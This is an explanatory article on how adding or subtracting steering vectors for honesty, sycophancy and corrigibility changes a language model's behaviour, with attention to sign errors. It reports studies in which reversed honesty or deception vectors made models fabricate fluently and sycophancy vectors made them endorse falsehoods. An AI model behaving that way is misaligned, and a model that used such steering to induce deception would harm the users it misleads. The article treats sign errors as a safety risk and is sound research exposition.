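# Steering vectors for values: opposite directions and the risk of sign errors

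## What is a steering vector, and what does its sign do?

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal computations while it runs, to change how the model behaves. Unlike fine-tuning, steering doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers set by training), and unlike prompting, it doesn't change the input text. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) treats steering as another way to adapt a model, with the practical advantage that anyone can undo it immediately by no longer adding the vector. Researchers have built steering vectors for tone and topic, and for traits that matter to safety, such as honesty, refusal of harmful requests, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and corrigibility (willingness to let people correct or change the system). They can add or subtract any of these vectors, and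 the sign determines which way the vector pushes the model's behavior.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It starts with a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a second part that works on each position separately.

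Each layer computes something from the vectors it receives and adds the result to them, so at any depth the vector at a token's position equals the original token vector plus the output of every layer so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final sum into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and the process starts again.

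An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one token. In work on steering, it usually means the value of the residual stream at that layer and token. Activations in GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, have 1,600 numbers, and those in large models can have tens of thousands. We can picture an activation as a point in a space with one dimension for each number.

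The additive design makes steering possible. Elhage and colleagues observe that whatever a layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. If a researcher adds her own vector halfway through the model, the later layers process it like an earlier layer's output, because nothing marks it as coming from outside.

### Concepts as directions

The added vector can have an intelligible effect only if some direction in the space of activations corresponds to an intelligible concept. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent concepts as directions in that space. Vectors for single words are an old example. The step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", so adding the step from "man" to "woman" to the vector for "king" gives a vector near "queen".

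Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong version, on which every concept that a network uses has a direction, from a weak one, on which some do. The strong version already has counterexamples: in some models the days of the week lie on a circle. The weak version is so loose that hardly any finding could refute it, and Lee and colleagues argue that a testable claim has to name the model, the layer, the concept and the data. Steering can live with that. A researcher needs a direction for one concept at one layer of one model, and she can find out whether it works by using it. (Whether a concept and its opposite lie on one line is a further claim, which the hypothesis leaves open.)

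### From one pair of prompts to many

The technique of moving along a direction to change a model's output is older than today's language models. By 2016, researchers had found a direction in image generators that corresponded to smiling. The technique took its familiar form for language models in the second half of 2023.

In August 2023, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*) ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate" and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations. They then multiplied the difference by a coefficient and added it to the model's activations while it continued another text. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unmodified model continued with an insult and the steered model with a declaration of love. In October, Zou, Phan and colleagues (*Representation Engineering*) wrote the operation with both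 signs, R′ = R ± v. They added an honesty vector to make a model more honest and subtracted it to make the model lie. In December, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*) replaced the single pair of prompts with a dataset of hundreds of pairs, which reduces the noise from unrelated differences between the two prompts in any one pair.

Contrastive activation addition starts from multiple-choice questions with two answers, one showing the trait and one showing its contrary. For corrigibility, one question tells the model that people would like it to speak with more slang and less formality, and asks whether it consents. Answer A consents and answer B does not. The researcher makes two prompts from this question, identical except that one ends in the letter A and the other in the letter B. She runs the model on each and records the activation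 at the letter, at one chosen layer. Then she subtracts the activation for the contrary answer from the activation for the trait answer. Everything before the letter is the same in both prompts, so much of what the two activations have in common drops out. She does this for every question in the dataset and averages the differences:

v = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

N is the number of questions, aᵢ⁺ is the activation for the trait answer to question i, and aᵢ⁻ is the activation for the contrary answer. Averaging the differences gives the same vector as subtracting the mean contrary activation from the mean trait activation, so the result is called a difference-in-means vector. *Selective Steering* (2026) describes this as the most established way to construct a steering vector.

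Averaging also reduces some incidental differences between the answers. For example, the letters A and B leave their own traces in the activations, which Panickssery and colleagues could see when they plotted them. If the trait answer is A in half of the questions and B in the other half, these traces point in opposite directions and roughly cancel. They chose the layer by trying every one, and found the strongest effects around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter version. The procedure involves no training, and making a vector took them less than five minutes on a single graphics processor.

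Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, also give a theoretical reason to prefer the average, which they state as a theorem. If one fixed vector is added to the activation for every contrary answer, the mean of the differences brings the results closest to the activations for the matching trait answers, measured by average squared distance. This is because the point with the smallest average squared distance to a set of points is always their mean. Exchanging the two groups reverses every difference, so the best fixed shift from the trait answers to the contrary ones is exactly −v. Im and Li accordingly expect a negative coefficient to steer a model towards the negative examples. However, the theorem concerns distances between activations and does not guarantee what the model will write after the shift.

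The negative examples determine what the reversed vector steers the model toward. Turner and colleagues give hate or indifference as possible counterparts to love, and these would lead to quite different behavior. They also made a vector for weddings by subtracting "I do not talk about weddings constantly" from "I talk about weddings constantly". Since weddings have no opposite, reversing that vector should at most make the model avoid the subject.

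### Other ways to get a vector

Zou and colleagues mainly used principal component analysis, which finds the direction v along which a set of points varies most. They applied it to the differences between paired activations. Because v and −v are equally good answers, the researcher needs an extra step to decide which one represents the trait. *EasySteer* (2025) compares the average projections of the positive and negative examples onto v, and reverses v if the average for the negative examples is higher.

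A researcher can also train a classifier to tell the two groups of activations apart and use its weights as the direction. Or she can train the vector itself, adjusting it until the model, with the vector added, gives high probability to texts that show the trait.

In Im and Li's tests on a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, the mean of differences beat both principal components and the classifier on all seven behaviours. For corrigibility, the model gave the intended answer on 90% of questions with the mean of differences, against 68% with the principal component of the differences and 82% with the classifier. Trained methods have since improved. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods on two of Google's Gemma 2 models and found that learned interventions tended to balance effect and side effects better than training-free ones. The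 two results are compatible because Im and Li's only trained competitor was a classifier, which learns to separate activations rather than to produce text.

The same comparison is a reason for modesty about steering in general. Every steering method that Yang and colleagues tried either produced no more of the target behaviour than a prompt written by another language model, or did more damage elsewhere, for instance to fluency or test performance. Effect and damage generally grew together as the steering got stronger. Unlike a prompt, steering has a strength that can be set with a number, and that number can be positive or negative.

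### The formula and its sign

However a researcher obtains v, the standard way to apply it is the same:

h′ = h + αv

In this formula, h is the activation the model computed, α is a number called the coefficient (or multiplier, in many papers), and h′ is the activation passed to the rest of the network in place of h. Contrastive activation addition makes this replacement at every token position after the user's prompt. The size of α determines how strongly the activation is changed, and its sign determines the direction of the change.

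Coefficient sizes are hard to compare across papers because researchers scale v differently. Turner and colleagues describe coefficients of up to about 15 as typical, while Panickssery and colleagues ran most of their tests at 1 and −1. These differences in scale don't affect the sign, since multiplying a vector by a positive number never reverses its direction.

An invented case with activations of only two numbers shows the arithmetic. Say that one question gives (4, 5) for the trait answer and (3, 4) for the contrary answer, and that another gives (2, 1) and (1, 2). The differences are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and their average is v = (1, 0). The second coordinate varied for reasons unconnected with the trait, and averaging has removed it. Now suppose that the model, in ordinary use, computes h = (3, 4):

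- With α = 2, the result is (3, 4) + 2 × (1, 0) = (5, 4).
- With α = −2, the result is (3, 4) − 2 × (1, 0) = (1, 4).

Only the coordinate that carries the trait changes, and the 4 stays the same. Along that coordinate, the trait answers averaged 3 and the contrary answers averaged 2. So α = −1 would have brought this activation level with the average contrary answer, and α = −2 takes it one step past. We can't tell from the geometry what a real network would write from there.

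Panickssery and colleagues give an example with the same two coefficients from a real model, Llama 2. They told it that people should eat only dessert at every meal and asked for its opinion. With a sycophancy vector added at α = 2, the model called this a great idea and praised the saving in cooking and washing up. At α = −2, it declined to recommend the diet and pointed to the sugar, calories and fat. Subtracting the vector gave the better answer because the vector stood for a fault. With an honesty vector, the safe choice is to add it, so the sign alone doesn't show whether an edit is the intended one.

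In code, the two interventions differ by one character. The Python library steering-vectors has a function that applies a vector to a model, and the coefficient is one of its arguments, with a default of 1.0. In the invented case, a programmer writes `multiplier=2.0` for the first intervention and `multiplier=-2.0` for the reverse. Both values are valid, so the program runs normally with either one.

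This raises two questions about any vector that stands for a value. The first is whether subtracting it produces the opposite value. Subtracting an honesty vector might make a model lie fluently, which would be a coherent opposite, but it might also just make the model less careful about the truth, or make it write gibberish. The second is whether someone could subtract the vector by mistake in a system where it was supposed to be a safety measure. A well-known sign mistake has already happened in training. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) report in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that a flipped sign in their code trained OpenAI's GPT-2 to write the kind of text that human raters scored worst.

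## Does a direction for a value also contain its opposite?

Every vector v has a negative, −v, which points in the opposite direction. This holds for an honesty vector, a wedding vector or a list of random numbers. Whether −v also represents the opposite concept depends on the particular network. It might represent that concept, something unrelated, or nothing at all.

Researchers use the word "direction" both for a line and for one way along it, and only the second has a sign. As *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) explains, a vector u and its negative span the same line, so the line alone doesn't determine which end of a gender axis is masculine. For that we need a coordinate, uᵀ(h − h₀), which measures how far an activation h lies along u from a chosen baseline h₀. Moving the baseline can turn a positive coordinate negative without changing the activation. A negative coordinate on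 an honesty axis may therefore mean only that a text is less honest than the average text in the dataset used to set the baseline.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, find both uses of the word "direction" in a well-known experiment by Arditi and colleagues, who computed a difference-in-means vector for refusal. They added the vector to activations, an operation that depends on its sign and length. They also used directional ablation, which removes each activation's component along the vector and depends on neither. Ablation replaces h with h − (uᵀh)u, where u is the vector scaled to length 1, and −u gives the same result because the two minus signs cancel. Yao and colleagues accept both operations but object to treating them as evidence about the same mathematical object. A successful ablation is therefore evidence that the line through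 u matters to refusal, but it doesn't show what the network does with the opposite direction, −u.

### Counterfactual pairs

The strong and weak versions of the linear representation hypothesis do not require a concept and its opposite to have opposite directions. Lee and colleagues distinguish a third, causal version, which is relevant to opposites because it defines a concept by a contrast. It comes from Park, Choe and Veitch's *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2023).

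Park and colleagues define a concept as anything about a text that can change while the rest stays the same, such as its language or the sex of the person it describes. They consider concepts with two ordered values, such as male⇒female. Two outputs that differ only in the value of the concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman", form a counterfactual pair.

Their model of the last step of text generation has two kinds of vectors. Each context x has a vector λ(x), each possible next word y has a vector γ(y), and the probability of y is proportional to exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(y)). The concept male⇒female has a linear representation among the word vectors if there is one vector g such that, for every pair,

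γ(female word) − γ(male word) = k·g, with k > 0.

The number k may differ from pair to pair, but it must be positive, so the differences from male to female words must all point in the same direction, not just lie on one line. Reversing the order of every pair changes the sign of every difference, so −g represents female⇒male. For a concept of this kind, the opposite direction does represent the opposite concept, because the concept is defined by both ends.

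The effect of steering follows from the same model. Let ℓ be the vector that represents male⇒female among the contexts. Park and colleagues prove that ℓᵀg is positive. Adding cℓ to the context vector changes the log odds of "queen" against "king" by c·k·ℓᵀg, which is linear in c. Suppose the two words start out equally likely and k·ℓᵀg = 1. At c = 2 the odds are e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, so "queen" gets 88% of the probability that the two words share. At c = −2, "king" gets 88%. In this model, subtracting cℓ changes the log odds by exactly as much as adding it, in the opposite direction, at any strength. Neither changes the odds of "queen" against the French "reine", since language can vary independently of sex.

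The experiments used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. According to the survey by Lee and colleagues, the experiments revealed such directions for gender, translation, plurals and country-capital pairs, but not for the relation of a part to its whole.

There are three obstacles to applying this result to an honesty vector. One is that the theorem covers only the relative odds of the two members of a pair. Steering could shift the odds between "king" and "queen" as predicted while making both words very unlikely, and the model would then write something else.

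Another limit is that the formula for P(y | x) describes only the last layer, just before the network turns its final vector into probabilities, as Lee and colleagues stress. The same limit applies to *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024), a theoretical account of why these directions arise, which also defines a concept's direction by positive multiples. Researchers usually steer in the middle of the network, and no theorem here covers what the later, nonlinear layers do with the changed activation.

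The main obstacle for values is that they don't come in pairs of words. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) gives truthfulness as an example of a concept that no specific pair of tokens expresses, and a LessWrong post, *intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, adds sycophancy. Contrastive activation addition pairs whole answers instead. Reversing those pairs still reverses the vector, but the proof that the reversed vector has the mirror-image effect on the output no longer applies.

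### Features with only one side

Many concepts have no opposite. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extended the earlier theory to cover such concepts, including whether a text is about an animal. A text that isn't about an animal could be about countless other things, none of which is the opposite of an animal.

The best-known example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

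h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + ...

Each dᵢ is a feature's direction, each fᵢ measures how strongly that feature is present, and b is a constant. For any given token, most fᵢ are zero and none is negative. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports that the bridge feature was, on average, the most active feature on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Raising the feature's activation made the model write about the bridge.

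Suppose a sentence about the bridge has a value of 5 on this feature. Subtracting 5 times the direction takes the value to 0, where it already is for nearly all other text, and the model should stop writing about the bridge. Subtracting 10 times the direction takes the value to −5. In the autoencoder's terms, no ordinary text has that value, so training would have given it no meaning. If honesty worked like this, moderate subtraction would make the model ignore honesty, and stronger subtraction would have unpredictable results. Lying might have a separate direction.

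However, we can't use the autoencoder to find out whether the model's own features are one-sided, because its design rules out negative values. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that a two-sided axis often takes up two entries in this kind of autoencoder's dictionary, one for each side. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) removes the restriction. A common design keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, while AbsTopK keeps the k values furthest from zero in either direction. With candidate values of 3, −5 and 1 and k = 1, the common design keeps the 3 and AbsTopK keeps the −5. On pairs of sentences that differed only in "man" and "woman", one AbsTopK feature was positive for "man" and negative for "woman". Across four language models, AbsTopK did better than the two standard designs in the comparison.

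So at least some of the one-sidedness comes from the tool. But a two-sided feature was likely for "man" and "woman" because they are a counterfactual pair. Allowing negative values doesn't create an opposite for a concept that lacks one, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

Opposite directions also don't correspond to opposite meanings for concepts that need more than one dimension. If the days of the week sit evenly on a circle, the point directly across from Monday falls between Thursday and Friday, but people don't think of that point as Monday's opposite.

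### Two unrelated features on one line

The direction opposite a feature may also represent something else. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied small networks that compressed many features into fewer dimensions and then recovered them. The features were artificial and independent, so none was the opposite of another. Each was zero most of the time and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1.

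The simplest case has two features, x₁ and x₂, and a single dimension. The network can store them as h = x₁ − x₂, with one feature pointing up the line and the other pointing down. To read them back, it computes ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h), where ReLU is a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone:

| x₁ | x₂ | h | recovered x₁ | recovered x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
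| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A network can store two features in one dimension by giving them opposite directions. This works when only one of the features is present and fails when both are. If the features are rare, they rarely occur together, so the failure is rare too. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement antipodal, and their networks learned it without being designed to. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, a network with two dimensions and five features stored the four most important ones as two antipodal pairs. When each was absent 90% of the time, the network arranged all five as a pentagon.

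In such a network, subtracting enough of the vector for feature 1 activates the unrelated feature 2. If a steering vector for a value behaved this way, reversing it would produce fluent, specific text that had nothing to do with the value.

Features with opposite meanings would also suit this arrangement, because it causes problems only when both features are present together, and a text is seldom both cheerful and gloomy about the same thing. So if two features point in opposite directions, we still have to check what they respond to before calling their meanings opposite.

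Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, has since added to the doubt. It argues that the field misread the classic evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together, including a circuit in an image model that Cammarata had helped to discover. If the essay is right, unrelated features at opposite ends of a line may be uncommon in practice. But its evidence about single neurons is another reason to look at the two signs separately.

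### The two signs of a neuron

The part of each layer that works on one token position at a time contains thousands of units called neurons. Each neuron computes a number, its activation in the older and narrower sense, and adds that number times a fixed vector w to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore treats a neuron as a steering vector that the context turns on, with the activation as its coefficient.

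In older designs with ReLU, the coefficient on a neuron's output vector w could never be negative. Llama 3 and Qwen3 models compute it as the product of a gate, which is close to zero when shut, and a second factor that can be positive or negative. When the gate is open and the second factor is negative, the neuron adds a negative multiple of w. These networks therefore routinely add both positive and negative multiples of the same vector, and researchers can check what each sign is used for.

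The negative direction often has its own function. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in layer 28 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that promotes the token "John", both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's gate opens only when its activation is negative, so the vector that promotes "John" is −w. Assuming that a neuron's positive direction holds its meaning would give the wrong sign here.

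A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, as *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) explains. Cammarata estimates that in the model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata acknowledges that the exact percentages depend on what counts as one job. The inneratom-ai paper is a critical reply, but it is about how many neurons a model needs for each token and does not dispute the separation of the signs. Because the estimate counts each pole separately, it doesn't show whether a neuron's two poles ever have opposite jobs. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons in a Qwen model had most of their influence at both extremes, when their activations were above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

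Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, tested the negative side by removing it. They studied a neuron's pre-activation, the number it computes before its activation function. Many researchers had treated a negative pre-activation as meaning the neuron was off, a habit left over from ReLU. The team took the roughly 1% of neurons in each layer that best separated similar inputs and set only their negative pre-activations to zero. Grammar suffered badly in three models from different families. To do as much general damage with the neurons that separated inputs least, they had to alter roughly 20% to 50% of them, depending on the model, and even then grammar suffered much less.

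The pairs of tokens that one neuron separated most were mainly grammatical words, such as "for" and "the". In eight of the top ten pairs, both tokens had negative values, one much more negative than the other, so the sign didn't distinguish them.

The *Neuron Persona Library*, a website, is the most extensive test of pushing neurons both ways. It pushed each of the 442,368 neurons of Qwen3-8B up and then down, and asked the model who it was each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. With one neuron in layer 7 pushed up, it said it was a smallpox virus, a reply with no obvious opposite. The data are limited because the test used a single question, another language model sorted the replies, and about a third of the replies to strong pushes changed when only the batch (the prompts processed together) changed.

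An honesty vector averaged over hundreds of pairs of contrary answers is more likely to have a meaningful opposite than a single neuron's vector is. But the network's later layers receive only the sum in the residual stream. Since the network's components use w and −w for separate purposes, the fact that v promotes honesty is only weak evidence about what −v does.

### Reading a concept and writing it

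A vector can also lack a clean opposite because it was the wrong vector to steer with. This can happen when a researcher steers with the weights of a trained classifier, also called a probe. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes two vectors that this practice confuses. The network adds a feature's representation vector to the activation when the feature is present. A researcher measures the feature by multiplying the activation by the feature's probe vector. To work perfectly, a probe vector has to be at right angles to the representation vectors of all other features, but it need not point in the same direction as its own feature's representation vector.

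They illustrate this with two features, "cat" and "happy", whose representation vectors are not at right angles. We can put invented numbers on it. Let the representation vectors be (1, 0) for cat and (1, 1) for happy. The probe for cat is then (1, −1), since multiplying it by (1, 0) gives 1 and multiplying it by (1, 1) gives 0. The two ways of subtracting "cat" have different results:

- Subtracting the representation vector (1, 0) lowers cat by 1 and leaves happy alone.
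- Subtracting the probe vector (1, −1) changes the activation by (−1, 1), which equals −2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1). Cat falls by 2 and happy rises by 1.

The probe detected cats perfectly, but subtracting it still made the text happier. Subtracting a probe for honesty might likewise change how confident or polite the text is, and someone who saw only the resulting text could mistake this change for part of the opposite of honesty.

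Yao and colleagues give a more general reason to distinguish representation vectors from probes. If we changed the units of one coordinate so that all its values doubled, a representation vector's entry for that coordinate would double and a probe's entry would halve. Software stores both as lists of numbers of the same length, but to convert one into the other, a researcher must choose a way of measuring angles and lengths, which the activations alone don't determine. Difference-in-means vectors are differences between activations, so they belong with the representation vectors and avoid this confusion.

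### Small pushes and large ones

Despite these exceptions, subtracting a steering vector often lowers the trait that adding it raises. Calculus explains much of this without any assumption about what the vector means.

Let s(α) be the average score for some behavior when a researcher adds αv, for example the share of honest answers. If the software samples its tokens at random, each possible reply has a probability that changes smoothly with α in networks with smooth activation functions, so the average changes smoothly too. (If the software always picks the likeliest token, the reply can jump from one text to another.) Near zero, a smooth function has the expansion

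s(α) − s(0) = aα + bα² + ...

The number a is the slope at zero. Replacing α with −α reverses the sign of the first term and leaves the second unchanged. When α is small, α² is much smaller, so the first term dominates. As long as a isn't zero, small pushes in opposite directions have opposite effects on the score.

Take a = 10 and b = 4, and ignore the later terms:

| Size of α | Effect of adding | Effect of subtracting |
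|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +1.04 | −0.96 |
| 1 | +14 | −6 |
| 2.5 | +50 | 0 |
| 3 | +66 | +6 |

At a strength of 0.1, adding and subtracting the vector have nearly equal and opposite effects. At 1, the effects still have opposite signs, but subtracting changes the score less than half as much as adding does. The score is lowest at α = −1.25, where it has fallen by 6.25. It then rises as α becomes more negative, and at α = −3 subtracting the vector increases the trait it was supposed to reduce. Experiments with altruism vectors, described later, show a reversal of this kind. A researcher who tests both signs can separate the linear and quadratic terms. At a given strength, the average of the two effects is bα² and half the difference between them is aα. At a strength of 3, these are 36 and 30.

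The argument holds even if v is not a direction for the trait. An honesty score will almost always have some slope, however slight, along a vector of random numbers, so small pushes along and against that vector will change the score in opposite directions. Finding that weak subtraction lowers honesty is therefore no evidence that the network represents dishonesty at −v. A lower score also doesn't necessarily mean that the model is being dishonest, since the share of honest answers also falls when the model merely hedges.

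The argument has one exception that matters for safety. Suppose s is the share of harmful replies and the unsteered model gives none. The share can't go below zero, so s is at its minimum when α = 0, and if s is smooth, its slope there is zero. Adding or subtracting the vector can therefore only increase s or leave it unchanged.

The last-layer theorem is a special case of this. At the last layer, the log of the odds between two words is exactly aα at any strength, so a turn like the one at −1.25 can't happen. In the middle of a network, the later layers add the bα² term and the terms after it.

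### One vector, four tasks

A model's response to a steering vector can be far from linear in the coefficient. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, built an extreme case, using gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment used to train networks) to learn a single vector v and four coefficients. Adding v scaled by each coefficient steered a language model toward a different task and not toward the other three. One of the tasks was to write with negative sentiment. In a second experiment, Hewitt learned two vectors that each steered well for their own task, but whose sum steered for a third, unrelated task.

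The experiments test two ideas that Chris Olah of Anthropic described in a July 2024 note on the Transformer Circuits Thread: that a network combines concepts by adding their vectors, and that a longer vector means a more intense version of the same concept. Olah considered this linear behavior more fundamental than whether each feature has only one dimension, and wrote that its failure would send researchers "back to the drawing board". Lengthening Hewitt's vector changes the subject instead of intensifying the same concept. If multiplying a vector by a positive number can change the subject, there is no general reason to expect that multiplying it by −1 will keep the subject and reverse the attitude.

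This is consistent with the expansion in α. Each of the four tasks has its own score with its own slope at zero, and very small pushes still have the effect described. The four coefficients lie outside the range where the slope determines the outcome.

One objection is that the vector is unnatural. Hewitt searched for one with this strange property, and it may not be surprising that one exists in a space of thousands of dimensions. A difference-in-means vector comes from the model's own activations on ordinary text, so the network may handle it in a more orderly way. Hewitt anticipates this objection and rejects it, arguing that vectors learned by gradient descent steer better than averages and disturb the rest of the output less, and that an average of activations in a high-dimensional space is itself an odd object that the network may never produce. Hewitt thinks anyone who believes naturalness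 matters should define it and show that the definition excludes these examples, but allows that such a definition may exist and that some directions may really be linear.

The reply is stronger against the general hypothesis than against any one vector. Hewitt has proved that a network can respond to a line in this way, but the example was found by looking for an exception, and it does not show that networks respond this way to the honesty or sycophancy vectors people actually use. Even so, anyone who relies on the sign has to show that it works as they assume. Testing a steering vector at +1 does not establish what it does at −1 or −3. Those effects have to be measured separately, and that includes reading what the model wrote.

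## What happens when honesty and sycophancy vectors are subtracted?

Researchers have steered language models by adding and subtracting honesty and sycophancy vectors since 2023. Some compare the probabilities that a model gives to fixed answers, such as A and B or Yes and No. Others let the model write freely and have a person or another model grade the text. Only the second kind of test can reveal coherent opposite behavior, because the probability of an honest answer can fall from 80% to 60% without the model ever writing a lie.

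A study can test a reversed honesty vector under another name. Swapping the honest and deceptive examples reverses a difference-in-means vector. Most papers would call the result a deception vector, and adding it is the same as subtracting the honesty vector.

### The first experiments

In the summer of 2023, Nina Panickssery, who then published under the name Rimsky, computed a sycophancy vector for Llama-2-7B, a base model not trained as an assistant. She used 5,000 pairs of sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers from an Anthropic dataset of opinion questions. She then added or subtracted multiples of the vector late in the network while the model answered questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. Adding the vector lowered the model's score, and subtracting it raised the score. The opinion questions had no right answers, so the vector apparently captured something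 that also affects whether the model repeats popular falsehoods.

A follow-up post, *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering* (2023), switched to Llama-2-7B-chat, which Meta had trained with human feedback. Panickssery steered it at single layers from 21 to 28, often with multipliers of ±40 or ±50. Claude 2 and GPT-4 graded its written answers to 200 TruthfulQA questions from 0 to 100, and the scores fell as the multiplier rose. In one reply at +50, the model called 2 + 2 = 5 "an absolute truth". At +40, it wrote that the Aztec Empire was older than Oxford University while giving dates that showed the reverse, but at −40 it said the university was older.

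Zou and colleagues tested an honesty vector made from true statements that the model processed under instructions to be honest or dishonest. Their formula omits the coefficient. When asked for a fact about the world, the model answered that Everest is the highest mountain. When the researchers subtracted the vector, the model lied about the same fact. When they added it, the model told the truth even though the prompt asked for a lie.

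These lies are fluent, but they are single examples, so they don't show how often the model lies. Zou and colleagues used the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which checks whether the model assigns the highest probability to the true answer, to measure the effect of adding a truthfulness vector rather than subtracting it. Accuracy rose from 31.0% to 34.1% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, and from 35.9% to 42.4% for the 13-billion-parameter one.

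### How often does a reversed honesty vector produce lies?

The best measurement so far comes from *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026). Each prompt gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct a scenario and a true fact, followed by a user's question about that fact. Some prompts ordered the model to be honest or to deceive, while others only described a situation in which deceiving the user would be advantageous. Luikham computed difference-in-means vectors for two kinds of deception, fabrication (stating something false) and omission (leaving out what the user needs to know), and added them at layers 19 to 32. GPT-4.1 Mini then graded the replies from 0 to 100 for each kind of deception.

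With vectors from the prompts that ordered deception, the average scores on prompts that only offered an incentive were:

| Kind of deception | Coefficient −1 | No steering | Coefficient +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 1.3 | 6.2 | 84.8 |
| Omission | 17.4 | 49.7 | 75.5 |

The right-hand column shows the effect of a sign error in an honesty edit. The intended edit would lower the fabrication score by about 5 points, but with the wrong sign it would raise the score by almost 79. A model that rarely fabricates has much more room to get worse than to improve. Telling the model to be honest gave little protection, as the fabrication score still rose from 0.0 to 78.3 on prompts with that instruction.

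Luikham also graded coherence and found that text quality deteriorated at coefficients beyond 1 in either direction, so the results at 1 come from before the model broke down. A human rater and the grading model agreed on whether a reply contained fabrication for 85% of 120 replies. These checks make the results the clearest evidence that −v can represent a coherent opposite of honesty, although they come from one model and invented scenarios.

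The result depends on which examples supply the vector. When Luikham took it from replies in which the model had deceived without being told to, the fabrication score reached only 45.9 on the incentive prompts. Subtracting the first vector turned 97% of fabricated replies into honest ones, but random vectors of the same strength did the same to 35% of them on average. Some of the apparent gain in honesty may therefore come from disturbing the model in any direction.

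A multiple-choice test might not have found the same thing. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) steered the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with deception and sycophancy directions at coefficients from −2 to 2. They scaled each direction so that a coefficient of +1 moved the average activation without the behavior to the average activation with it. At each setting, they measured the model's probabilities when it judged a text, and had another model grade what Llama wrote. These measurements can disagree, because a steering vector may change how a model classifies statements without changing what it writes, or the reverse.

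### Do the effects run in order?

*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) found that a model's honest replies generally became more common as the coefficient of an honesty vector increased and less common as it decreased. The prompts told the model to lie, for example by stating that Paris is the capital of Germany. At a coefficient of +1, 60% of replies were honest.

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) explicitly tested the order of the effects in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*. They studied the kind of sycophancy in which a model answers correctly, then switches to a wrong answer when the user objects. They tested Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B on questions from TruthfulQA, and used another language model to grade the written answers.

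They compared steering in three places: the residual stream, the output of each layer's MLP (the part that works on each token position separately), and a selection of attention heads (the parallel units that make up the attention part). In the residual stream and the MLPs, sycophancy did not change consistently with the coefficient. Steering several MLP layers at once could also produce repetitive nonsense. In the heads, sycophancy rose and fell fairly consistently with coefficients between −10 and 10.

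The next table gives the share of initially correct answers that the models abandoned after the user's objection, when Genadi and colleagues steered against sycophancy:

| Steering | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| MLP | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Random vectors in the heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |

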